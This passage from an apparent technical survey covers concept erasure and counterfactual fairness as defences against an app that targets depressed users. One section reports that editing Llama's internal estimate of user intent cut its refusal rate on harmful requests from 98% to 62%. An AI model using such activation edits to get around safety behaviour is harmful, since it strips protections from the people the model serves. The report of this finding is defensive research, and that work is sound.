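| LEACE followed by LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | Same as LEACE for linear probes; none for nonlinear ones | 55.9% | 65.5% |
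| Obliviator, using profession labels | Independence, if HSIC reaches zero | About 56% | About 61% |
| Simai and colleagues' method | Independence and no needless loss, under ideal conditions | About 56% | About 74% |

Protection against nonlinear probes reduced accuracy by 6 to 19 percentage points, compared with 2 for linear protection. Depression could be harder to erase without losing useful information. Simai and colleagues assume that everything worth keeping is independent of the erased attribute, but sleep, work and spending are all related to depression. In their simulations, small violations of this assumption did little damage. They warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness and that too little erasure can give a false sense of protection.

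### When the permitted task is related to depression

Suppose the app may use unemployment, because it offers a budgeting tool to unemployed people, but may not use depression. Suppose also that 40% of depressed users are unemployed, compared with 10% of other users. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that linear erasure involves an unavoidable conflict in such cases.

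Let *m*₁ be the average vector of users who are out of work and *m*₀ the average vector of those who have jobs. Suppose the eraser has made these averages the same for depressed users and others within each employment group. Across the whole population, the averages for depressed users and others then differ by

(0.4 − 0.1)(*m*₁ − *m*₀).

This is zero only if *m*₁ = *m*₀, in which case a linear model cannot use the vector to tell who is out of work. An eraser that equalizes the overall averages but keeps the unemployment signal must therefore leave depression readable among users with the same employment status.

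He and colleagues applied LEACE to vectors from four image models, for 85 pairs of facial attributes. In every model, the erased attribute remained detectable among images with the same task label. They also tested chest X-rays, with collapsed lungs as the permitted diagnosis and the presence of a chest tube as the private fact. After erasure, probes could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. But a probe that wasn't restricted to one diagnosis did worse at detecting tubes than guessing from the diagnosis alone, so an auditor who saw only that result might have concluded that the erasure had worked.

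A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE will always perform at chance, even if the representations still contain information about the vulnerability. An auditor should therefore use new data, try nonlinear probes and test within groups.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalizes the averages within each task group. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that a linear model had lost to LEACE. It is designed to leave in place whatever the permitted task reveals about the private attribute, which makes sense for hospitals sharing data but is a problem for the shopping app. Of the app's 1,000 users, 130 are out of work, and 40 of those (31%) are depressed. Showing the spending offer to all 130 would earn 120 and lose 90, a net gain of 30, even if the vector revealed nothing else about depression.

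### Language models' beliefs about their users

A chatbot's estimate of its user is spread across the internal vectors it computes while processing a conversation. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to read and rewrite this estimate. They give a model a conversation followed by multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as income, intent and emotional state (with options including stressed and sad). They treat the probabilities the model assigns to the answers as its beliefs about the user, which may be wrong.

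The method then uses two frozen copies of the model. The first receives the conversation, and a trained filter compresses one of its internal vectors from 4,096 numbers to 128. The second copy receives only the question, with the 128 numbers added to its own internal vector, so all its information about the user must come from those numbers. Training adjusts the compression and the way the numbers are added until the second copy's answers match the beliefs drawn from the full conversation.

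Probes could read the model's beliefs from the short vector almost as well as from the full one. Editing the short vector also changed those beliefs. In Llama-3.1-8B, edits aimed at a chosen attribute changed 78% of the answers about it, compared with 21% for edits of the same size to the full vector and 13% for random edits. The targeted edits to the short vector also changed 37% of answers about other attributes, so they were far from precise.

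Llama refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but 62% after the researchers shifted its internal estimate of the user's intent from hostile toward harmless. Changing its estimate of the user's gender had no more effect than a random edit. Holmov and colleagues note that anyone with access to a model's internals could misuse the technique to weaken its safety behavior. An operator could also use it to identify users who are sad.

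The finding is promising for a developer who wants to protect depressed users, because it suggests that some of a chatbot's treatment of people depends on an estimate of the user that can be found and edited. But the refusal experiment changed the estimate of the user's intent, not sadness, and it replaced that estimate with another instead of erasing it. The work covered three models of about 8 billion parameters.

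Finding the right representation to erase is also difficult. Earlier researchers trained probes on messages with explicit cues about the user. Holmov and colleagues found that such probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages but only 0.39 to 0.43 on what models had inferred about users from natural conversations. A developer who located depression by comparing messages that do and don't mention a diagnosis might erase the wrong representation, and the model could continue to infer depression from a user's complaints about sleep.

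In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied how indirect cues about users change a model's replies. The more a cue changed the model's internal vectors in certain layers, the more strongly the model tended to personalize its replies, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Removing the corresponding direction from those vectors reduced personalization, but it left the response to other cues intact only in some models and for some types of cue.

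Even a precise edit works only if someone names the right attribute to erase. In Williams and colleagues' experiment with favorite colors, erasing the model's estimate of gullibility would not have erased favorite color, which was the attribute the model was using.

### Erasure and continued training

The argument that perfect erasure stops the targeting holds only if the decision depends solely on the erased vector. In a chatbot, this condition fails if developers edit only one layer, because later layers can use vectors for other parts of the conversation to infer the attribute again. A system that receives the raw conversation again each night can also re-infer the attribute.

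Belrose and colleagues propose "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer in turn. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its text-prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no effect. Depression matters to far fewer sentences than grammar does, so erasing it should harm prediction less, but they did not test any concept that narrow. They suggest using scrubbing during training, but say it remains to be seen whether an optimizer would "circumvent" it by encoding the attribute nonlinearly.

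Studies of a related technique suggest that further training can undo erasure. This technique changes a model's weights to make it forget something, instead of filtering its vectors. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports an attempt to restore Van Gogh's style to six image generators, each altered in a different way to remove it. After 100 training steps on one image each, the style was absent from 72.5% of the images made by the most resistant model, but from fewer than 20% of those made by the other five.

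Those researchers restored the style deliberately, using examples of it, but training on other material can have a similar effect. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that when small networks were trained on unrelated data after a concept had been erased, their weights consistently moved back toward their values before erasure. The proposed reason is that the erased concept shared features with others that the network still needed. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks that had stopped producing certain patterns relearned most of them much faster than new networks learned them, because the internal representations had survived. After much longer training on other data, those representations also disappeared, along with most of the speed advantage.

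A filter that stays in place during training should be harder to undo. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* tests this by removing chosen directions from a language model's vectors throughout further training. According to the researchers' summary, the model learns to rely on other concepts, which can make it less sensitive to a misleading cue even when every training example contains that cue. An earlier version of the work, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt et al., 2025), eliminated a model's reliance on gender in one task. In a second task, where the model had to answer one multiple-choice question and ignore another, the method succeeded in 10 of 16 cases.

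This is the closest available evidence, but it comes from training on correct answers rather than training to maximize reward. No published experiment appears to have erased a mental health attribute from a model, continued to train the model for reward, and checked whether it began targeting vulnerable users again. The model in the gender task could fit its training data without using gender, whereas only depression determines whether the app gains or loses from the late-night offer. Any trace of depression that gets past the filter therefore brings in reward, and training will strengthen the model's use of it.

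## Counterfactual fairness as a constraint on decisions

Unlike erasure, which limits the information that reaches a decision, counterfactual fairness limits the decision itself. It requires that each person would have received the same decision had their protected attribute been different. By this standard, the app may show its 2 a.m. offer to a depressed user who works nights and would have received it even without depression, but not to a user who is awake because of depression.

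*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the requirement for attributes such as race and sex. Depression is harder to handle because it is unrecorded, comes and goes, and has causes of its own.

### The definition and its three steps

Let *D* be a user's depression, *X* the app's records of that user, *O* the decision, and *U* the background factors, meaning everything about the user that the causal graph leaves unexplained. A policy is counterfactually fair if, for every record *x*, every decision *o*, and every pair of values *d* and *d′* of the attribute,

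*P*(*O*[*D*←*d*] = *o* | *X* = *x*, *D* = *d*) = *P*(*O*[*D*←*d′*] = *o* | *X* = *x*, *D* = *d*).

Here *O*[*D*←*d′*] is the decision the causal model produces when depression is set to *d′*. Both sides start from the same evidence about the same user. The left side describes the decision this user actually faces, and the right side describes the decision they would have faced with the other value of *D*.

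We compute the right side in the usual three steps for a counterfactual. Suppose people without depression use their phones for an average of 20 minutes after midnight and depression adds 40 minutes, so *X* = 20 + 40*D* + *U*. The app shows the offer to anyone with more than 50 minutes, and one depressed user uses their phone for 70.

1. Infer the background factors. Since 70 − 20 − 40 = 10, this user's *U* is 10.
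2. Change the attribute. Set *D* to 0 and leave *U* at 10.
3. Recompute everything the attribute affects. Phone use becomes 20 + 10 = 30 minutes, and the app shows no offer.

The decision changes, so the policy is not counterfactually fair.

This differs from comparing two users with matching records. A user without depression who also has 70 minutes has a *U* of 50 and stays up late for other reasons. Kusner and colleagues point out that a policy based on *U* could treat the two users differently and still be fair. They also reject a weaker requirement that the attribute have no effect on average, because a policy could meet it while favoring half the population and harming the other half.

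### Three ways to satisfy the requirement

The simplest way to achieve counterfactual fairness is to base decisions only on non-descendants of the attribute, which are variables it doesn't affect. Changing the attribute leaves these variables the same, so the decision stays the same too. This approach requires only a judgment about which variables the attribute affects, but it may leave few usable variables. When Kusner and colleagues tried to predict the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students, they judged that race and sex affected every available score, so they had no usable inputs.

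They therefore tried assuming that a hidden background factor, the student's "knowledge", influences all the scores but is independent of race and sex. They estimated this factor from each student's entrance exam and earlier grades, allowing for the effects of race and sex on those scores, and used the estimate to predict first-year grades.

The other alternative was to predict each score from race and sex alone, subtract the prediction, and use the residual. In the phone example, the residual is *U*. Using residuals keeps more information but assumes that the attribute only adds to or subtracts from each score.

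The typical prediction error was 0.873 with all the data and 0.894 without race and sex. The two predictors designed to be fair had errors of 0.929 with inferred knowledge and 0.918 with residuals, which is 5% to 6% higher than with all the data. These predictors are fair only if the assumed causal model is right. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every variable could not fully confirm the model, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

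Inferring background factors and taking residuals both require knowing the protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues illustrate why with a car insurance example in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars overcharges that group. In a linear model, adding race as an input corrects this, because the model can then separate the preference due to race from the preference due to aggression.

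The shopping app can't make this correction because it has no record of who is depressed. If it wrongly classified the user with 70 minutes as not depressed, it would calculate a residual of 50 instead of 10 and treat the effect of the illness as a personal habit. The correction therefore fails for the depressed users the app doesn't detect. Replacing *D* with a probability estimated from phone use doesn't solve the problem either, because the "residual" would then be another function of phone use. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* likewise concludes that developers cannot directly apply measures of counterfactual fairness when records of the attribute are incomplete.

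### Decisions repeated over time

The app makes a decision every night, and tonight's records partly reflect what happened on earlier nights. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends counterfactual fairness to systems that learn from rewards over a series of decisions. At each step, the person's chance of receiving each action must be the same as if their attribute had always been different but they had received the same earlier actions.

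The method replaces each record with a list of versions, one for each value of the attribute. It starts by subtracting the average for the person's own group and adding the average for the other group. The depressed user's 70 minutes becomes 70 − 60 + 20 = 30, so the policy receives the pair (30, 70). A user without depression who has 30 minutes produces the same pair, because 30 − 20 + 60 = 70. The policy cannot distinguish these two users, so it has to treat them alike.

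Later records need a further correction, because the attribute has already influenced the person's history. The researchers fit a model, *μ*, that predicts the next state from the current state *s*, the action *a* and the attribute *z*. For another value of the attribute, *z′*, the counterfactual state at time *t* is

*s′*ₜ = *s*ₜ − *μ*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *z*) + *μ*(*s′*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *z′*).

The subtraction isolates whatever was unusual about this person at time *t*, and the formula adds that to the model's prediction for the counterfactual history. Once the rewards have been corrected in a similar way, any standard algorithm that learns from stored data can train a policy.

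The method assumes that the attribute is recorded and never changes, and that background factors add to the state and the reward. It also assumes that the current state summarizes all relevant history, and that no unrecorded factor influences both the system's actions and what follows them.

Wang and colleagues applied counterfactual fairness to PowerED, a program for patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week for 12 weeks, a learning system chose one of three options for each of 207 patients: a short automated call, a longer recorded one, or 20 minutes with a live counselor. The reward was higher when patients reported less risky opioid use. The researchers measured unfairness as the share of decisions that would change if the patient's education, age, sex or ethnicity were different.

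A policy trained on all the data had an unfairness of 0.39 to 0.61, depending on the attribute. Leaving out the attribute reduced this to between 0.08 and 0.21, and the new method to between 0.06 and 0.16. Reward fell most for sex, from 57.20 to 56.95. That drop is over a third of the gap between the policy trained on all the data and one that chose calls at random, which scored 56.53. But scores varied by up to 0.5 between repetitions, so the study could not measure the loss precisely.

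Background factors do not always add. For instance, depression might make night-time phone use more variable as well as longer. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by preserving a person's rank. A depressed user at the 75th percentile among comparable depressed users would receive the value at the 75th percentile among comparable users without depression. This requires only that a single background factor lie behind each recorded quantity and that the quantity always increase with that factor.

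They tested several methods on the PowerED data, with these results for unfairness:

| Attribute | All data | Attribute left out | Sequential preprocessing | Distribution mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Ethnicity | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Sex | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Age | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Distribution mapping did best for education and ethnicity. For sex, it did slightly worse than leaving the attribute out, possibly because sex was only weakly related to the patients' pain scores and the method's errors outweighed any benefit. The method's estimated reward ranged from 0.21 below that of the policy trained on all the data to 0.06 above it, again within the variation between repetitions. In simulations with larger samples and known counterfactuals, it produced the fairest of the trained policies, but with less reward than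 policies that made no correction.

In both studies, most of the improvement came from leaving out the attribute. The shopping app has never recorded depression, so it already has that improvement and could gain only the smaller reduction in unfairness that remains. To get it, the app would have to start recording which users are depressed and use that information every night to compute their counterfactual records. The unfairness scores for PowerED also depend on estimated counterfactuals, so an error in the causal assumptions could affect both the method and the scores used to evaluate it.

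### Job loss as a permitted signal

Even with perfect records of depression, the app could meet the requirement and still profitably target depressed users. Suppose 200 of its 1,000 users have lost a job, and the app shows the offer to all 200. Of these, 60 (30%) are depressed, compared with 40 (5%) of the other 800.

This policy is counterfactually fair because job loss is a cause of depression here, not a descendant of it. Yet the offer still reaches 60% of depressed users and about 16% of the rest. It earns 180 from the depressed users and loses 140 on the others, for a net gain of 40. The night-time rule, which counterfactual fairness forbids, reaches 60% of depressed users and 15% of the rest, for a net gain of 45. An optimizer restricted to counterfactually fair policies could therefore replace the night-time rule with this policy and gain only 5 less.

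Kusner and colleagues anticipated such cases. They argue that if using a cause of the protected attribute seems wrong, the protected attributes were poorly chosen, and the cause should usually be protected too. For example, if race is protected, the mother's race should be as well. Silva, one of the original authors, insists in a follow-up, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), that this advice was never part of the definition. Choosing what to protect is a value judgment, and the definition takes that choice as given.

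Depression, unlike race, has many causes that an app might record, such as job loss, divorce, bereavement and chronic pain. Protecting job loss would stop the app from using it to target the spending offer, but also from using it to recommend the budgeting tool to people who are out of work. Protecting the other causes would raise the same problem.

In principle, a counterfactually fair policy could even select exactly the users who are depressed. In the models for race and sex, the background factors are independent of the attribute, but depression has background factors of its own, such as inherited susceptibility. Suppose a person is depressed exactly when susceptibility and recent misfortunes together pass some threshold. Showing the offer to everyone past that threshold would be counterfactually fair, because neither susceptibility nor past misfortune is a descendant of depression. The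 definition would also allow an app to attempt this, although no app could infer susceptibility that accurately.

Because depression changes over time, the requirement must also specify which dates it covers. If it covers only tonight's depression, the app is allowed to use last week's night-time activity, which tonight's depression cannot have caused. That activity could still predict very well whether someone is depressed tonight. To rule out its use, the requirement would have to cover depression on every night that could have affected the records.

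Finally, counterfactual fairness restricts the use of a vulnerability but not influence on it, so the app could still profit by making people depressed.

### The dispute over equal rates

The job-loss policy gives depressed users the offer almost four times as often as other users. Demographic parity, a simpler requirement than counterfactual fairness, would rule out this policy because both groups would have to receive the offer at the same rate. Researchers disagree about how different the two requirements are.

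Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are nearly equivalent. They assume that background factors are independent of the protected attribute, as in the law school model. Under this assumption, the factors have the same distribution in both groups. A counterfactually fair decision depends on these factors and does not change with the attribute, so both groups receive favorable decisions at the same rate, as demographic parity requires.

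Rosenblatt and Witter also argue the converse, that a trivial change can make any predictor with equal rates counterfactually fair. The change is to treat the predictor's output as the estimated background factor and use that factor as the final prediction. The factor has the same distribution in both groups and stays the same when the attribute changes. They found that two simple methods for equalizing rates outperformed three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on accuracy, fairness and speed, and they conclude that the causal framework adds little.

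Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies equal rates in this special case, but not that equal rates imply counterfactual fairness. A number labelled a background factor is not necessarily a real feature of the person that would have stayed the same had their attribute been different. Suppose half of depressed users and half of the others browse clothes at night, while the rest browse electronics. If the app shows the offer to those browsing clothes, both groups receive it at the same rate. The policy is counterfactually fair if depression has no effect on what people browse. But if depression reverses everyone's preference, every user would have received the opposite decision had their depression status been different. Both situations produce the same statistics, so we could not tell them apart even with an experiment that made people depressed at random.

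Rosenblatt and Witter partly reply to this in their paper, where they say that they are given only a predictor and may build whatever causal model they like. That makes their theorem correct but limits what it can show about protecting anyone, because a model chosen to fit the predictor doesn't describe how depression affects people.

The argument that both sides accept also fails for depression, because depression and job loss are not independent. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies equal rates in a well-known university admissions case, but only when the attribute and the decision have no shared cause. Under the job-loss policy they do share a cause, so the policy can be counterfactually fair and still produce unequal rates.

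Shared causes can also make rates equal even when a decision does depend on the attribute. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that decides which teachers to fire. It fires 5.8% of teachers with weak classes and 5.8% of those with strong ones. But weak classes are more common in poor neighborhoods, where the system rarely fires anyone. If all teachers had weak classes, it would fire 13% of them, compared with about 4% if all had strong ones.

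Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, offer a way to reconcile the two positions. They prove that, under their assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to groups having the same distribution of predictions among people with the same background factor. For example, male and female students of equal ability must have the same distribution of predicted grades. Their method adjusts an existing predictor by ranking each student among others of the same sex and ability, then assigning the average prediction for that rank across the sexes. The proof assumes that ability can be recovered from the recorded data and that chance events, such as a distracting neighbor, would be redrawn in the counterfactual world.

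The job-loss policy passes the same kind of comparison. Everyone who has lost a job receives the offer, depressed or not, and nobody else does, so the rates are equal within each employment group. They are unequal overall because depressed users are much more likely to have lost a job. Requiring equal overall rates would rule out this policy, but it would still permit the clothes-browsing policy in the world where depression reverses everyone's preference.

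### When the requirement forbids help

Counterfactual fairness rules out helpful responses to depression along with harmful ones. Suppose showing a helpline number does 3 units of good for a depressed user and 1 unit of harm, through annoyance, to anyone else. Showing it to users active after 2 a.m. would do a net 45 units of good, but it would violate counterfactual fairness. Showing it to everyone would do more harm than good. The app could still show it to users who have lost a job, but that would miss the 40 depressed users who haven't.

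The requirement makes more sense in PowerED, where it is meant to prevent a patient's ethnicity from determining whether they talk to a counselor. If it were applied to the severity of a patient's addiction, it would stop the program from giving more counseling to those who need it most.

Silva discusses a related objection from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic about a law school applicant whose disability halves their study time. They worry that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat this person as an average applicant. Silva disagrees, arguing that the applicant would have earned better grades without the disability, so a sensible predictor based on both actual and counterfactual grades would rank them at least as high as someone with the same grades and no disability.

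But Silva sees a more serious difficulty, which is that the disability will still make studying harder after admission, so ignoring it may not help the applicant. Likewise, a bank that disregards the prejudice a business owner faces may approve a loan that the owner then struggles to repay. Silva proposes that institutions share more of the risk, for instance through public funds for such loans or easier transfers between university programs. A shop selling on credit to depressed customers could similarly offer longer return periods, but counterfactual fairness wouldn't require it to.

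One response is to apply the requirement only to decisions against the user's interest, which would permit the helpline. Another is to forbid only some of the routes by which depression affects a decision.

### Bounds when the causal model is uncertain

Data are often not enough to determine whether a policy is counterfactually fair, as the clothes-browsing example shows. Makhlouf and colleagues explain that a causal quantity is identifiable only if every model with the same graph and the same observed probabilities gives it the same value. When it isn't identifiable, researchers can still use partial identification, which means calculating the range of values it could have.

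The night-time rule shows how this works. If depression and night-time activity have no shared cause, 60% of users would be active at night if depressed and 15% if not. The data do not show how far these two groups overlap. If everyone who would be active without depression would also be active with it, depression changes the decision for 60 − 15 = 45% of users. If nobody is in both groups, it changes the decision for 60 + 15 = 75%. The true figure is between these two values, and more data would not narrow the range. But even the lowest value is far above zero, so the rule is certainly unfair if there is no shared cause.

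In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) automated such calculations for more complicated graphs. Their procedure first looks for causal graphs that fit the data and discards those that contradict background knowledge. It then samples thousands of possible distributions of the hidden factors, together with equations that reproduce the data, and calculates the fairness measure for each. The middle 95% of the results form the reported interval. The researchers prove that a limited number of categories is enough to represent the hidden factors, even though these could take infinitely many forms. For example, 17 categories are enough for four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes.

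They applied this to the risk scores that an algorithm gives defendants in the COMPAS data. Some of the intervals showed the direction of an effect. For women with a misdemeanor charge and at most two earlier offenses, being male would have raised the chance of a high score by 8 to 47 percentage points. For women with a felony charge and more than two earlier offenses, it would have lowered the chance by 2 to 41 points. The interval for how much shared causes explained the effect of age was about 42 points wide, too wide to support any conclusion.

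The result for race closely resembles the job-loss example. The inferred graph had no path from race to the score, so COMPAS was counterfactually fair with respect to race. Yet shared causes, which might include where people live, accounted for a gap of 23 to 28 percentage points between Black defendants and others in the chance of a high score. Rho and colleagues argue that this should still count as unfair, since an algorithm produces the score and nobody knows all the shared causes. The finding of fairness also depends heavily on the graph. Their own introductory example includes an arrow from race to criminal record, because judges may be biased, and with such an arrow the effect of race on the score might not be zero.

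The job-loss policy is just as sensitive to the graph, because depression can also cause job loss. If that alone explained the correlation, job loss would be a descendant of depression, and the share of users whose decision depends on depression would be between 44% and 76%. If job loss causes depression but not the reverse, the share is zero. The app's statistics are the same in both cases. *Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) points out more generally that two parties with different causal models can disagree about whether the same decisions are counterfactually fair.

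Kusner and colleagues suggest handling such disagreements cautiously, by requiring a policy to be approximately fair under every plausible model. This requirement would block the job-loss policy, because that policy is unfair if depression causes job loss. It would also stop the app from recommending the budgeting tool on the basis of job loss.

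## Constraints on particular causal paths

An operator may want a user's depression to lead to offers of support but not to more spending offers. Full counterfactual fairness cannot separate these effects when both pass through the same decision, because it forbids any effect of depression on that decision. Path-specific methods evaluate each path through the causal graph separately.

If separate systems chose the app's spending offers and helpline messages, the operator could apply counterfactual fairness only to the offers. But many systems compute one score and use it for several purposes. Suppose the app uses each user's night-time activity and searches for support to compute a contact score, which determines how many late-night messages they receive. Some messages are spending offers and others link to a support service. The operator is willing to contact people more often because they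 look for help, but not because an illness keeps them awake.

### Measuring the effect along one route

Let *D* be 1 for a depressed user and 0 otherwise, *N* night-time use, *H* searches for support and *S* the contact score. Suppose that

*N* = 0.8*D* + *u*, *H* = 0.6*D* + *v*, and *S* = 0.5*N* + 0.3*H*,

where *u* and *v* stand for everything else that affects night-time use and searches. In a linear model like this one, we multiply the numbers along each route and add up the routes.

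| Route from depression to the score | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Through night-time use (forbidden) | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Through searches for support (permitted) | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Both | 0.40 + 0.18 | 0.58 |

The 0.40 is a path-specific effect. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define such effects for models of any form, using counterfactuals. Variables on the chosen routes behave as if the attribute had one value, and variables on all other routes behave as if it had the other. Let *N*(1) be a user's night-time use if depressed and *H*(0) their searches if not. The effect along the forbidden route is then the average of

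*S*(*N*(1), *H*(0)) − *S*(*N*(0), *H*(0)).

A person can't be depressed for the purpose of its effect on their sleep and healthy for the purpose of its effect on their searches, but other causes can sometimes be separated in this way. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a nicotine patch, which exposes someone to as much nicotine as a smoker but as little smoke as a non-smoker.

An analyst with records of who is depressed could estimate the mixture from ordinary data by combining night-time use typical of depressed users with searches typical of everyone else. This works only if neither kind of behavior affects the other and no hidden factor affects both depression and the recorded behavior, or both the behavior and the score.

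### Proxy and resolving variables

Judging every path in a large graph is laborious, so Kilbertus and colleagues ask people to label variables instead. They call a variable resolving if people accept the protected attribute's influence on it as non-discriminatory. Their example is the choice of department at the University of California, Berkeley, where women were admitted less often overall because they applied to more competitive departments. In the app, searches for support would be resolving. Night-time use would be a proxy in their narrower sense, which covers only descendants of the protected attribute that people label as objectionable.

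The labels support two defaults. A skeptic treats every path from the attribute to the decision as suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable. Someone with what Kilbertus and colleagues call the benevolent viewpoint accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy. The two disagree about unlabeled features, such as how long a user takes to reply to messages. If depression affects reply time, the skeptic would exclude it, while someone with the benevolent viewpoint would let the app use it.

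Leaving a proxy out of the inputs is not enough if it also affects other features. Kilbertus and colleagues propose a four-step procedure for removing its influence:

1. In the causal model, set the proxy to a fixed value, *p*, and remove the arrows that point into it.
2. Substitute the equations into one another until the prediction depends only on *p* and on variables that have no causes in the model.
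3. Choose weights that stop *p* from affecting the prediction.
4. Fit the remaining weights to the data.

Suppose each hour of night-time use adds two page views, and depression also adds some directly, so that page views are *X* = *aD* + 2*N* + *w*, where *w* stands for other influences. A prediction that gives night-time use a weight of *j* and page views a weight of *k* becomes, after the first two steps,

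(*j* + 2*k*)*p* + *k*(*aD* + *w*).

The proxy has no influence if *j* = −2*k*. The app must therefore base its prediction on *X* − 2*N*, the page views that night-time use does not account for.

This procedure doesn't require the app to know who is depressed, but it removes the influence of only one named proxy. The corrected feature equals *aD* + *w*, so it still carries the direct effect of depression on page views, and an optimizer could use it to target depressed users.

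The analyst also has to know that an hour of night-time use causes two extra page views. Regressing page views on night-time use would overestimate this effect, because depression raises both. Kilbertus and colleagues warn that subtracting a regression estimate, a common way to make features "fair", can go wrong for this reason.

The skeptic's rule is harder to enforce because the prediction needs depression itself as an input to cancel all of its effects except those that pass through a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues show that, without this input, no general method can remove the forbidden influence and keep all of the permitted influence. Their work is theoretical and includes no experiments.

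### Subtracting the forbidden effect

In a linear model where the attribute is recorded, subtracting the path-specific effect from the ordinary prediction gives a fair prediction, as Chiappa and Gillam (2018) show in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) derives the same correction for an individual's outcome.

For example, a depressed user with night-time use of 1.2 and searches of 0.9 has a contact score of 0.6 + 0.27 = 0.87. Depression accounts for 0.8 of the night-time use, so night-time use would be 0.4 without it. The recomputed score is 0.2 + 0.27 = 0.47, which is 0.40 lower. Deleting night-time use would reduce the score to 0.27, because it would also remove the night-time use unrelated to depression.

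The app has to subtract 0.40 from depressed users and nothing from anyone else, but it can't identify who is depressed. Suppose it multiplies 0.40 by each user's chance of depression, estimated only from whether they were active after 2 a.m. That chance is 31% for users who were active and 5% for the rest. Because many depressed users sleep through the night and some healthy ones don't, the average estimate is 20% for depressed users and 9% for others. The app would subtract about 0.08 from the average depressed user and 0.035 from the average healthy one, so the forbidden gap would shrink from 0.40 to about 0.35.

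A better estimate would remove more of the gap, but it would also give the app a more accurate detector of depression. The operator would have to keep that detector away from the system that chooses spending offers.

### Training under a constraint

Nabi and Shpitser build the restriction into training. They fit a model to the data as closely as possible while keeping the estimated effect along the forbidden causal paths between two chosen limits. They describe the result as a model of a nearby "fair world".

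One test of such a constraint used the COMPAS data to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It allowed race to affect the prediction through prior convictions but not directly. In an unconstrained model, a white defendant's odds of reoffending would have been 1.3 times as high if that person had been Black with the same convictions. Holding this ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Deleting race instead reduced accuracy to 64.0%.

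Accuracy fell more in the Adult census data, where they predicted whether people had high incomes and forbade both the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status. The unconstrained ratio was 3.16, and constraining it reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Deleting the sex variable kept accuracy at 82% but did not remove the discrimination as they defined it.

Much of the loss probably comes from how Nabi and Shpitser treat new people. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) describes this as a key difficulty with the method. A new person's marital status, education and job come from the real world, so they already reflect the forbidden influence. Nabi and Shpitser therefore ignore the person's actual values and average over those that are likely under the fair model. In the Adult data, this leaves only age, nationality and sex to distinguish people.

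The constraint can also appear to work when it has failed. In a simulation where the true forbidden effect was about 3, Nabi and Shpitser deliberately used a wrong model of the outcome. The fitted model seemed to keep the effect between −0.5 and 0.5, but an estimator that did not depend on the outcome model gave 3.07. They recommend such robust estimators whenever developers choose a model for its predictive accuracy, which is usual in machine learning.

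### Correcting the features

Chiappa and Gillam's method keeps more information about each person because it corrects only the features along forbidden routes, as in the calculation that reduced night-time use from 1.2 to 0.4. In the general version given in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019), the predictor uses the attribute's non-descendants and fairly influenced descendants unchanged, along with corrected versions of its other descendants.

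The correction can leave some of depression's effect in the data if the assumed equations are wrong. Suppose depression adds 0.8 to night-time use on average, but 1.2 for young users and 0.4 for older ones. Subtracting 0.8 for every depressed user would leave 0.4 too much in the records of the young ones, and the app would treat the excess as part of their ordinary habits. To address this, Chiappa and Gillam represent those habits with a hidden variable and penalize the model when the variable's distribution differs between groups.

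To test the method, they altered the Berkeley admissions data to add direct discrimination against women. Predictions that used this discrimination were 71.6% accurate, and those based only on department were 67.9% accurate. Their method reached 67.1%, close to the best possible without the forbidden route.

In the Adult data, the fair predictions were 81.7% accurate before the penalty took effect, but the hidden variable for marital status differed greatly between men and women. After 10,000 more training steps with the penalty, that difference had fallen by more than 99% and accuracy was 79.4%. After another 5,000 steps, accuracy fell to 74.0%, no better than a model that had learned nothing, so the result depends on when training stops.

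### Protecting individuals as well as averages

An average effect of zero can hide large effects on individuals, as in the clothes-browsing example. In *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2020) therefore try to limit the probability that the forbidden route changes a person's decision.

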